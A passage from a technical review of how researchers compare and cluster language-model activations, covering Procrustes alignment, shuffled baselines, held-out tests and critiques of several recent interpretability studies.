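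After the same correction, this overlap generally rose with capability, as did the overlap of neighbours. Both trends weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree. How much a shared link counts depends heavily on their strictness setting. If two models differ by 10% on a distance, the link counts for 0.91 at the most tolerant of three settings and for less than 0.0001 at the next most tolerant.

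These results suggest that the type of information matters more than the scale. But a minimum spanning tree also captures local structure, because it always links each point to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the agreement is local.

Wu and Khosla (2026) report what looks like the opposite pattern in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 language models on sentences from the web by correlating the ranks of the distances between sentences. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they counted only the closest neighbours.

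The two findings are compatible because Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked how much agreement there is at each scale. Two models can also share many neighbours while ordering them differently by distance. Distances among close neighbours differ little, so a little noise can change their ranks.

The trend in shared neighbours also depends on the inputs. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst et al., 2026) compared 21 newer language models with the image model DINOv3. With detailed human-written captions, the corrected neighbour score correlated at 0.66 with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.46 before correction, and with another set of short captions it was 0.26, which was not significant.

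On two datasets with human-written captions, an image model and a language model shared a little over 30% of their neighbours, while two models of the same kind shared about half. A score is easier to interpret with a reference point like this than alone. A researcher could add one for Procrustes by including two copies of one model trained from different random seeds.

### Shuffling within domains

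Shuffling all the pairings tests whether two models have anything in common. A score may beat this baseline only because both models separate animals from tools, even if they arrange the individual animals in unrelated ways.

In the example with four concepts, the domain means hold 80% of the variance. Swapping dog and horse in model B reduces the second singular value from 0.2 to 0 and leaves the first at 0.8. The two animals now relate to the tools differently in the two models, but the domain means still match, so S is 0.8.

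The same holds for more concepts. Suppose the domain means match perfectly and hold 80% of the variance in both models, and the researcher shuffles concepts within each domain:

1. Rotate one set so that its domain means lie on those of the other. The means contribute 0.8 to the similarity.
2. The concepts' deviations from their domain means contribute a positive amount for some shuffles and a negative amount for others, and average zero.
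3. The best rotation does at least as well as this one, so the average similarity is at least 0.8.

In high dimensions, S can be far higher after shuffling concepts within domains than after shuffling all of them. Suppose the 30 concepts of the running example have five equally spaced domain means and vary around them equally in 25 other directions. The six concepts in each domain are then all the same distance apart, so a rotation can swap any of them, and S is 1 after every within-domain shuffle. Shuffling all 30 concepts would give only about 0.6. Against this baseline, the real score of 1 would look highly significant, although neither model's arrangement distinguishes one animal from another.

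Wu and Khosla give a similar example with 20 points in five classes. Both sets have the same class centres, but the points within each class are in a different order. The correlation is 0.93 over all distances but −0.16 for nearest neighbours.

To test for finer agreement, the researcher shuffles the pairing only within domains. In one model, the six animals swap places with one another, as do the six tools, and so on. The researcher then refits the rotation and recalculates S. If the real pairing scores higher than nearly all of these shuffles, the models share structure beyond the domains. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind whenever inputs come in groups. For the 600 activation vectors, the researcher should again move each concept's prompts together and keep each prompt matched to the same template in the other model.

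Subtracting each domain's own mean from its concepts in both models before the alignment makes the score easier to read. In the four-concept example, this gives a similarity of 1 for the original pairing and 0 after the swap, instead of 1 and 0.8. The subtraction is harmless here because the researcher is no longer asking whether the domains are separate. (It would distort a silhouette, as an earlier section explains.)

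A positive result can still come from smaller groups within a domain. It may reflect only that both models separate mammals from other animals, or long words from short ones. Milano and Nolfi's instructions combine six action phrases, six colours and three objects, so two models could match well just by grouping instructions that share words. Shuffling only among instructions with the same action would show whether the match depends on more than grouping by action.

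The researcher can also test the arrangement of the domains by shuffling whole domains. But five domains can be paired in only 120 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008.

### Held-out points and flexible maps

Fitting the rotation on some points and scoring it on others largely removes chance alignment. If two sets are unrelated, a rotation fitted to the first 25 concepts will align the other five no better than chance, so their similarity will be close to zero on average.

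With so few concepts, however, a real match can also fail this test. Twenty-five centred points determine the rotation in at most 24 directions out of 4,096. If the remaining concepts differ from the others mostly outside those directions, the rotation there is arbitrary. A better test is to fit the rotation on thousands of ordinary sentences and then apply it to all 30 concepts, which shows whether the models' general correspondence extends to them.

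Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used a held-out test to compare rotation with more flexible maps. They took language models that had each learned only one language, and recorded their activations for about 5,000 sentences and their translations. For each of 36 language pairs, they fitted three kinds of map in each direction on 80% of the sentences:

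- a rotation or reflection;
- an affine map, which can also stretch, shear and shift the points;
- a small neural network, which can bend the space as well.

They then mapped the remaining sentences from one model to the other and checked whether the nearest point, by cosine similarity, was the correct translation.

| Map | Mean squared error | Correct translation found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
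| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Affine | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |

The rotation's error was more than 1.5 times the affine map's, but the rotation found the right translation more often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the flexible maps reduce the error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorts the angles the search relies on. They did not test this explanation separately.

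A large alignment error may do little harm if it is spread over many directions. Suppose a mapped sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its correct translation, and both vectors have length 1. The squared distance between them is 0.8, which is large, but random vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have cosine similarities within about 0.03 of zero, so the correct translation is still easy to identify among them. Real sentences are more alike than random vectors, which makes the correct translation harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues found that the rotation's error lay mostly outside the target model's main directions.

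The rotation also worked on a different task. They gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the country's name. They then rotated these activations and put them into the German model while it processed a sentence about another country. This raised the probability of the English model's answer in 85% of cases. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random ones in about half. The measure counts any increase in probability, even if the German model's top answer stays the same. Still, the result shows that the German model can use some of the rotated information, which geometric similarity alone could not show.

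Held-out points are even more important for flexible maps than for rotations. An affine map can send 30 concepts in 4,096 dimensions exactly to almost any 30 targets, just as a linear probe can fit random labels.

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested rotations on held-out inputs for 44 image and language models. They used PCA to give each pair of models the same number of dimensions and whitened the results. The direction from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, agreed better between models than the concepts' positions did. For pairs of language models, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for directions and 0.36 for positions. For an image model paired with a language model, the averages were 0.49 and 0.25. For models with random weights, the similarity of directions was near zero.

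Centring partly explains the difference. Shang and colleagues added each model's mean back before comparing positions, whereas subtracting one concept from another cancels the mean, and ordinary Procrustes alignment also removes it. For centred points, the sum of the dot products between matching differences is proportional to the sum of the dot products between matching points, so S already measures agreement about differences between concepts. The result is therefore good evidence for a shared arrangement, but not for a kind of structure that Procrustes alignment does not detect.

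Held-out tests can also show what the agreement depends on. Wu and Khosla fitted rotations on ordinary sentences and then, without refitting, changed the sentences given to one of the two models. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected the match, while changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced it much more. Much of the agreement between models on sentences like the first pair must therefore come from the words they contain, not from who did what to whom.

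### Aligning one domain with another

Procrustes alignment can also compare how a single model internally arranges two domains, such as animals and tools. The calculation is the same, with one domain's concepts as X and the other's as Y, but it is harder to decide which concepts to pair. Two models' points for the word "dog" belong together because they represent the same word, whereas a dog has no natural counterpart among tools.

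Some pairs of domains have a matching that comes from outside the model. Countries match with their capitals, animals with their young, and present-tense verbs with their past-tense forms. A high similarity between countries and capitals would mean that if the model places France closer to Spain than to Japan, it tends to place Paris closer to Madrid than to Tokyo. Both domains need the same number of concepts, so the researcher has to leave out any that have no partner.

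Choosing how to pair the concepts after looking at the activations makes the result circular. Six animals and six tools can be paired in 720 ways, and the best of these will fit well by chance, just as the best of many layer pairs does. If the animals and the tools each lie roughly along a line, pairing them in order will produce a close fit whatever the two lines represent. Pairing them by physical size is a fair test only if the researcher decides on it beforehand.

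Chance alignment is also worst here because single domains are small. Two unrelated sets of six random points in 4,096 dimensions have a similarity above 0.999 after Procrustes alignment. With six pairs, a permutation test that tries every possible pairing can't give a p-value below 1/720, and there is no good way to add pairs in several domains. Countries and capitals work better because there are over a hundred of each.

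Within a single model, the researcher can often skip the rotation, because both domains use the same coordinates and can be compared for the same arrangement in the same orientation. After centring and scaling, the unrotated similarity is the sum of the diagonal entries of XᵀY. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated sets. For six random pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the unrotated similarity has a standard deviation of only about 0.007, while the rotated similarity is always near 1.

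If the model gets from each country to its capital by adding the same vector, the arrangements match without any rotation, and the unrotated and rotated scores are both 1. If it arranges the capitals like the countries but in other directions, only the rotated score is high. The quarter turn in the four-concept example gives an unrotated score of 0 and a rotated score of 1. A high unrotated score is more convincing than a high rotated one because the researcher hasn't fitted anything to get it.

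The prompts can produce a match in either case. If the activations for France and Paris come from the same sentence, they share its context, as do those for Japan and Tokyo. The matched pairs would then vary together even if the model did not represent which city is each country's capital. Recording activations for the two domains from separate prompts, with every template used for every concept, avoids this.

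Procrustes similarity also doesn't measure how far apart two domains are, because centring removes the distance between their means. Countries and capitals would have the same similarity whether they overlapped completely or formed two distant clumps, as long as the internal arrangement of each stayed the same.

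## What studies of language models have measured

Researchers have measured how the internal vectors of language models group by labels such as language, personality trait and exam subject. Several of these studies do not report the score expected by chance, so readers have to work out from the study design what each result rules out.

### Requests in several languages

*LASA* scores translated requests in two ways at every layer. For the language score, all the English requests form one group, all the Swahili ones another, and so on. For the meaning score, each group contains all the translations of a single request, such as "How can I build a bomb?" The paper's "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where the meaning score exceeds the language score by the most.

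In Llama 3.1 8B, the meaning score rises towards the middle of the network and then falls, while the language score does the opposite. The gap between the two scores is largest at layer 14 of 32. In six Qwen models, it is largest between 45% and 68% of the way through the network. The paper concludes that the position of this bottleneck scales with the number of layers, but the evidence for this is mixed, because the bottleneck is at layer 29 both in a Qwen2.5 model with 48 layers and in one with 64.

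Every request appears in every language, which prevents differences in topic from inflating the language score and differences between languages from inflating the meaning score. Shared words are also unlikely to explain the pattern, because languages such as Thai, Bengali and Arabic use different scripts. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's translations with ones from Google Translate or Meta's NLLB. Length could still contribute, since a long request tends to be long in every language. Each group contains only one request and its translations, so the meaning score doesn't measure whether requests on related topics lie close together.

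*LASA* gives no shuffled-label baseline, and chance affects the two scores differently. With ten languages, 100 requests and distances that vary independently by 10%, shuffled labels would give about −0.015 for the ten language groups but about −0.08 for the 100 meaning groups, because b, the average distance to the nearest other group, is the smallest of 99 averages instead of nine. Grouping by language also lowers the meaning score, since each request appears only once per language. If two requests in the same language were 1 apart and all others 2 apart, the language score would be 0.5 and the meaning score −0.05. A negative meaning score in an early layer would therefore not be evidence that the model pushes translations apart.

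The paper's safety experiment is better evidence that the middle layers matter. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize harmful requests from the activations at one layer, then trained the model to take the classifier's output into account. They trained only in English, Chinese and Korean, but tested the model in ten languages. With the classifier at the bottleneck, layer 14, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. With the classifier at the final layer, the share was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from the best ordinary training method. But they compared only five layers, the bottleneck and two near each end of the model, so layer 12 or 16 might have worked as well as layer 14.

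### Personality statements

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked models to name the personality trait that each of 60 short statements belongs to, and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. The statements came from the Big Five Inventory 2, a questionnaire with 12 statements for each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. In the deeper layers, the silhouette score for the five traits tended to fall, and the average distance between statements about the same trait generally rose.

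Linear probes could still separate the traits in the later layers, even though this pattern suggests that the model gradually loses the distinction between them. Harada and Hamada trained each probe on 59 statements and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and stayed high from about a fifth of the way through the network to the end.

The projection may explain the conflict. Harada and Hamada computed both the silhouette and the distances on a two-dimensional UMAP plot, so the fall could come from how UMAP distorted the distances in each layer. Chance scores also differ in two dimensions. Random labels for five groups of 12 would give a silhouette of roughly −0.1 in a round two-dimensional cloud, but almost 0 in thousands of dimensions. To find out whether the traits become less compact, a researcher would have to score the original activations and compare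 each layer's score with the score for shuffled labels.

All the statements share one prompt template, so differences in the instructions can't explain the probes' accuracy, but similar wording could. The questionnaire divides each trait into three narrower facets with four statements each, so a probe tested on one statement has usually been trained on three similar ones from the same facet. Leaving a whole facet out of training would be a stricter test. Polarity could also lower the silhouette score. Half of the statements for each trait describe its low end, such as being quiet for extraversion, so the model may group statements partly by whether they describe a high or a low level.

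Harada and Hamada also tested whether the model uses the information. They found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond selectively to one trait, then raised the activations of neurons for a target trait and lowered the activations of neurons for the correct trait. At layer 16, this switched the probe's prediction to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but changing neurons only in that layer had almost no effect on the trait the model named. Changing neurons throughout the network made the model name the target trait up to about half the time, but it often named a third trait instead.

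### Latent reasoning

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paired two copies of a language model in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*. One copy writes the text. The other, called the coprocessor, takes in the first copy's internal state and returns a fixed number of vectors, called latents, which the first copy uses as extra input. If this arrangement supports step-by-step reasoning, one might expect different latents to do different jobs.

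To test this, the researchers recorded the coprocessor's last hidden layer on many inputs and labelled each activation vector by the latent's position, from 1 to 12 or 16. They computed Euclidean silhouettes for these labels. They also used PCA to find the directions that hold 97% of one latent's variance, then measured how much of every other latent's variance lies in the same directions. The table gives the average overlap. Its last column, reported for GPT-2, gives the number of directions needed, out of 768.

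| Training | Silhouette | Overlap | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | −0.17 | 0.99 | about 2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.02 | 0.91 | about 161 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 0.45 | 0.94 | about 60 |
| Countdown with a penalty for similar latents | 0.99 | 0.55 | not reported |

The score of −0.17 is unlikely to be the small-sample effect of random labels, because each latent has many points. Overlap between latents can produce a negative score even if points from the same latent don't avoid each other. For example, if three latents vary along one line with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the middle one scores about −0.13, because most of its points are closer on average to the points of one of the other latents than to those of their own. With 16 overlapping latents, there are more latents that could be closer to a given point than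 its own. Coda-Forno and colleagues reasonably take the negative score as a sign that the latents are mixed together.

On GSM8K, they introduced the latents in stages, and the silhouette score rose from −0.05 to a reported 0.019 as accuracy rose from 11.2% to 31.5%. They call the change of sign a qualitative shift, but their appendix lists negative scores for 11 of the 12 latents, and the average of all 12 is −0.03. If every latent has the same number of points, the overall score should also be −0.03, which would mean the sign did not change. Zero is also not a natural threshold, for reasons given in the section on negative silhouettes.

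The Countdown latents have a fairly high silhouette and also a high overlap. Both can be high because PCA subtracts each latent's own mean, so the overlap does not depend on how far apart the latents are. Two distant clusters that spread out in the same directions have a high silhouette and an overlap near 1. The silhouette is also an average over latents that differ widely, with the first scoring 0.91 and the last two only 0.03.

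Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the directions make up a small part of the space, so a high overlap is not automatic. In GPT-2, two random directions would capture less than 1% of the variance if it were spread evenly. But it may not be spread evenly, because Timkey and van Schijndel found oversized coordinates in GPT-2. If one or two of these hold nearly all the variance in every latent, the overlap will be close to 1 even if the latents carry different information in the other directions. Standardizing the coordinates and repeating the calculation would test this. The test matters most for the model trained on general text, where two directions are enough.

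The silhouette of 0.99 mainly shows that the penalty worked, since the penalty directly pushes different latents towards right angles. The change in accuracy is more informative. Using 16 latents, the model solved 62.6% of Countdown puzzles with the penalty and 51.1% without it. However, the penalty did not consistently help on GSM8K, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a higher silhouette doesn't always mean better performance.

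### Features that are active together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied features, the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's activations. They treated each feature's direction as a point, using about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These directions show how the autoencoder breaks down activations, so they describe the activations only indirectly.

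The researchers did not choose the labels by topic or use the directions to find them. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, counted which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, and grouped features that tended to occur together. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other mainly on English prose. They called these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain, and tested in two ways whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions:

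- They grouped the features a second time, by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Shuffling the labels of one grouping gave the baseline.
- They trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features they had held out. Replacing the directions with random ones gave the baseline.

The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines. The agreement isn't circular, because the labels come from activity and not position. This and the held-out test make the study one of the best-controlled of its kind.

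Still, the figure of 954 standard deviations measures certainty, not how cleanly the lobes separate. Both baselines also treat the features as independent, but sparse autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features, which may point in nearly the same direction and be active on the same documents. A stricter baseline would keep these near-duplicates together, as with the 20 prompts for each concept in the running example. An autoencoder trained on a network with random weights would be another useful control, since similar tokens could produce similar features even in that network.

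Li, Michaud and colleagues also measured how quickly the eigenvalues fall from one principal component to the next. Over the 100 largest, the i-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.47 at layer 12, compared with 1/i^0.24 at layer 0 and 1/i^0.25 at layer 24. They suggest that the middle layers may compress information. The effect is modest. If the eigenvalues followed these curves exactly, the participation ratio of the 100 components would be about 70 at layer 12 and 93 at layer 0, so neither layer is close to collapsing onto a few components.

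If the step from Austria to Vienna matches the one from Switzerland to Bern, the four points should form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. A search for such shapes in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B found mostly noise, because the main direction of variation reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. The shapes became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis (LDA) removed such directions. Silhouette scores computed after the same step were highest in the middle layers, but because LDA uses the labels, that score needs to be checked on held-out data.

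### Exam questions by subject and by answer

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of preparing a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects: putting solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and training the model further on such questions (fine-tuning). The researchers used the last-token activations for 9,181 questions as data points, taken from models in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

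The researchers used an algorithm that finds regions where the points are dense, instead of using silhouettes. It does not require the number of clusters in advance or assume that they are round. The researchers then compared the clusters with the 57 subjects and with the four answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Labels | Model | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
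|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, early layers | Llama 3 8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | low |
| Subject, early layers | Llama 3 70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | low |
| Answer letter, later layers | Llama 3 8B | low | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Answer letter, later layers | Llama 3 70B | 0.3, falling to 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

With five examples, the clusters in early layers matched subjects closely. In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the points came from a single subject. Related subjects, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, were also close together.

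The examples may account for much of this. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set that has only five per subject, and describe the longer prompts as contextually relevant. If the examples match the question's subject, every law question comes with the same five law examples, perhaps in a different order. The activations could then group by subject because the prompts share hundreds of words, even if the model had not yet processed the question. This would explain why the index rises with every added example, and it is the same confound as with the template. A researcher could test for it by using examples from a different subject than the question's and checking which of the two subjects the activations group by. The score without examples, about 0.25, is the safer estimate of how far the questions alone form groups by subject.

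This problem does not affect the result for answers, because questions with the same answer letter come from many subjects. In the smaller models, fine-tuning and prompting with five examples gave similar accuracy, but only fine-tuning produced clusters for the answers. A few-shot model can therefore choose the right letter without forming compact groups. Doimo and colleagues explain that activations can lie on the correct side of the boundary between two answers but close to it, which leaves no gap between the groups. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the two methods gave much more similar clusters, so the contrast between them does not hold for every model.

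They also estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply. The peak was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five and 21 after fine-tuning. These estimates use distances between near neighbours, so the objections to such estimators apply here. Llama 2 7B had no peak, but its clusters still changed from subjects to answers in the middle of the network, as in the other models, so this change doesn't require a peak in dimension.

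### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the matrix that converts a model's final activations into a score for each next token. Each token has a vector in this matrix, so a concept such as "animal" corresponds to a set of vectors. They whitened the vectors of Google's Gemma-2B, then estimated one vector for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind.

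They claimed that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, and that hierarchy appears as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". Their 2025 conference slides also compare the cosine similarities between concepts with both distances in WordNet's hierarchy and similarities from shuffled vectors.

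Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that almost any concepts would give the same picture. They reran the original code on three kinds of controls:

- emotions, where joy turned out to be perpendicular to sadness instead of opposite to it;
- five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred random objects;
- the animal categories again, but with a random, untrained matrix.

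The right angles and simplices appeared in these controls too. The result for joy and sadness is weak evidence on its own, because both are emotions that occur in similar contexts, and it's not obvious that their vectors should be opposite. The other two controls are much stronger evidence, since random objects and an untrained matrix have no hierarchy to represent.

Golechha and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular. Suppose this is true of the six animals in the running example, and every vector has length 1:

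1. Let "animal" be the average of all six vectors. Its dot product with itself is 1/6.
2. Let "mammal" be the average of dog and horse. Its dot product with "animal" is also 1/6.
3. The dot product of "animal" with the step from "animal" to "mammal" is therefore 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, which means a right angle.

Replacing dog and horse with salmon and bee gives the same result, because the right angle appears whenever one set of words contains the other, whether or not the words name mammals. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors in their example rather than averaging them, which gives −2 instead of 0 for a group of three, but the argument works with averages.) Gemma-2B has more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. However, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in that many dimensions.

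They explain the simplices in a similar way. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. Finding that four categories form a tetrahedron is therefore no evidence about how the model represents them.

In reply, Park accepted that when one set of words contains another, right angles appear even after the vectors are shuffled. In a new control designed to remove this effect, the researchers split the data so that they estimated the vectors for a concept and its parent from words that did not overlap. The right angles then disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained with the real ones.

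The simplified case shows why this is a better test. Suppose "animal" is now the average of eagle, salmon and bee, while "mammal" is still the average of dog and horse. The two averages share no words, so their dot product is 0, while the dot product of "animal" with itself is 1/3. The cosine between "animal" and the step to "mammal" is about −0.63, far from a right angle. The angle is right only if dog and horse have the same dot product with "animal" as the words used to estimate it. The split therefore works like a held-out test of whether "animal" extends to animals that were not used to estimate it.

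The reply gives good evidence that the model's vectors for related words share something that random groups lack. The original right angles still don't count as evidence, because the nonsense categories had them too. On the simplices, Park replied that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a meaningful length as well as a direction, but this doesn't answer the objection to using the simplices as evidence.

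The related words could still have something other than the hierarchy in common, such as frequency. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency would test this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to words appearing together in text. If that is right, the structure is real, but the model may have learned it from word statistics without any separate knowledge of categories.

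Predicting the hierarchy from the vectors is a more demanding test than checking angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates directions for attributes and uses them to infer which concepts are kinds of others. Its best score was 77.1, for animals with a Llama model, where 100 would mean finding every relation in WordNet and no false ones. Its method did better than random baselines and a method based on each concept's average vector.

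### How labels, layers and distances change the answer

Four of the results come from Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, but the layer that stands out depends on the labels.

| Labels | Measure | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam subject, with five examples | Agreement with clusters | 3 to 4 |
| Same request in different languages | Meaning silhouette minus language silhouette | 14 |
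| Personality trait | Accuracy of a linear probe | 16 |
| Answer letter, after fine-tuning | Agreement with clusters | about 20 to 30 |

The claim that a model "groups by meaning in its middle layers" would be right for translations but wrong for exam subjects. Vocabulary alone is a strong clue to the subject of an English question, and shared examples make the subject even easier to identify, while matching a request in Thai with the same one in Swahili takes more processing. If *LASA* had used only English requests labelled by topic, its best layer might have been much earlier. The comparison is also rough because the measures differ, and the layer with the most accurate probe need not have the most compact groups.

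The choice of distance could also affect results beyond the UMAP scores and the overlap between latents. In Gemma-2B, for example, joy and sadness are perpendicular after whitening but might not be in the original space.

The studies agree most clearly that information can be available in a model's vectors even when they don't form compact groups. Probes could identify personality traits in layers where the silhouette was low, and few-shot models chose correct answers even though those answers formed no clusters. The studies also agree that groups can form for reasons that have little to do with the question, such as repeated examples, word length or a penalty during training. The most convincing results come from studies that derived their labels without using the vectors' positions, or tested the labels on held-out words.
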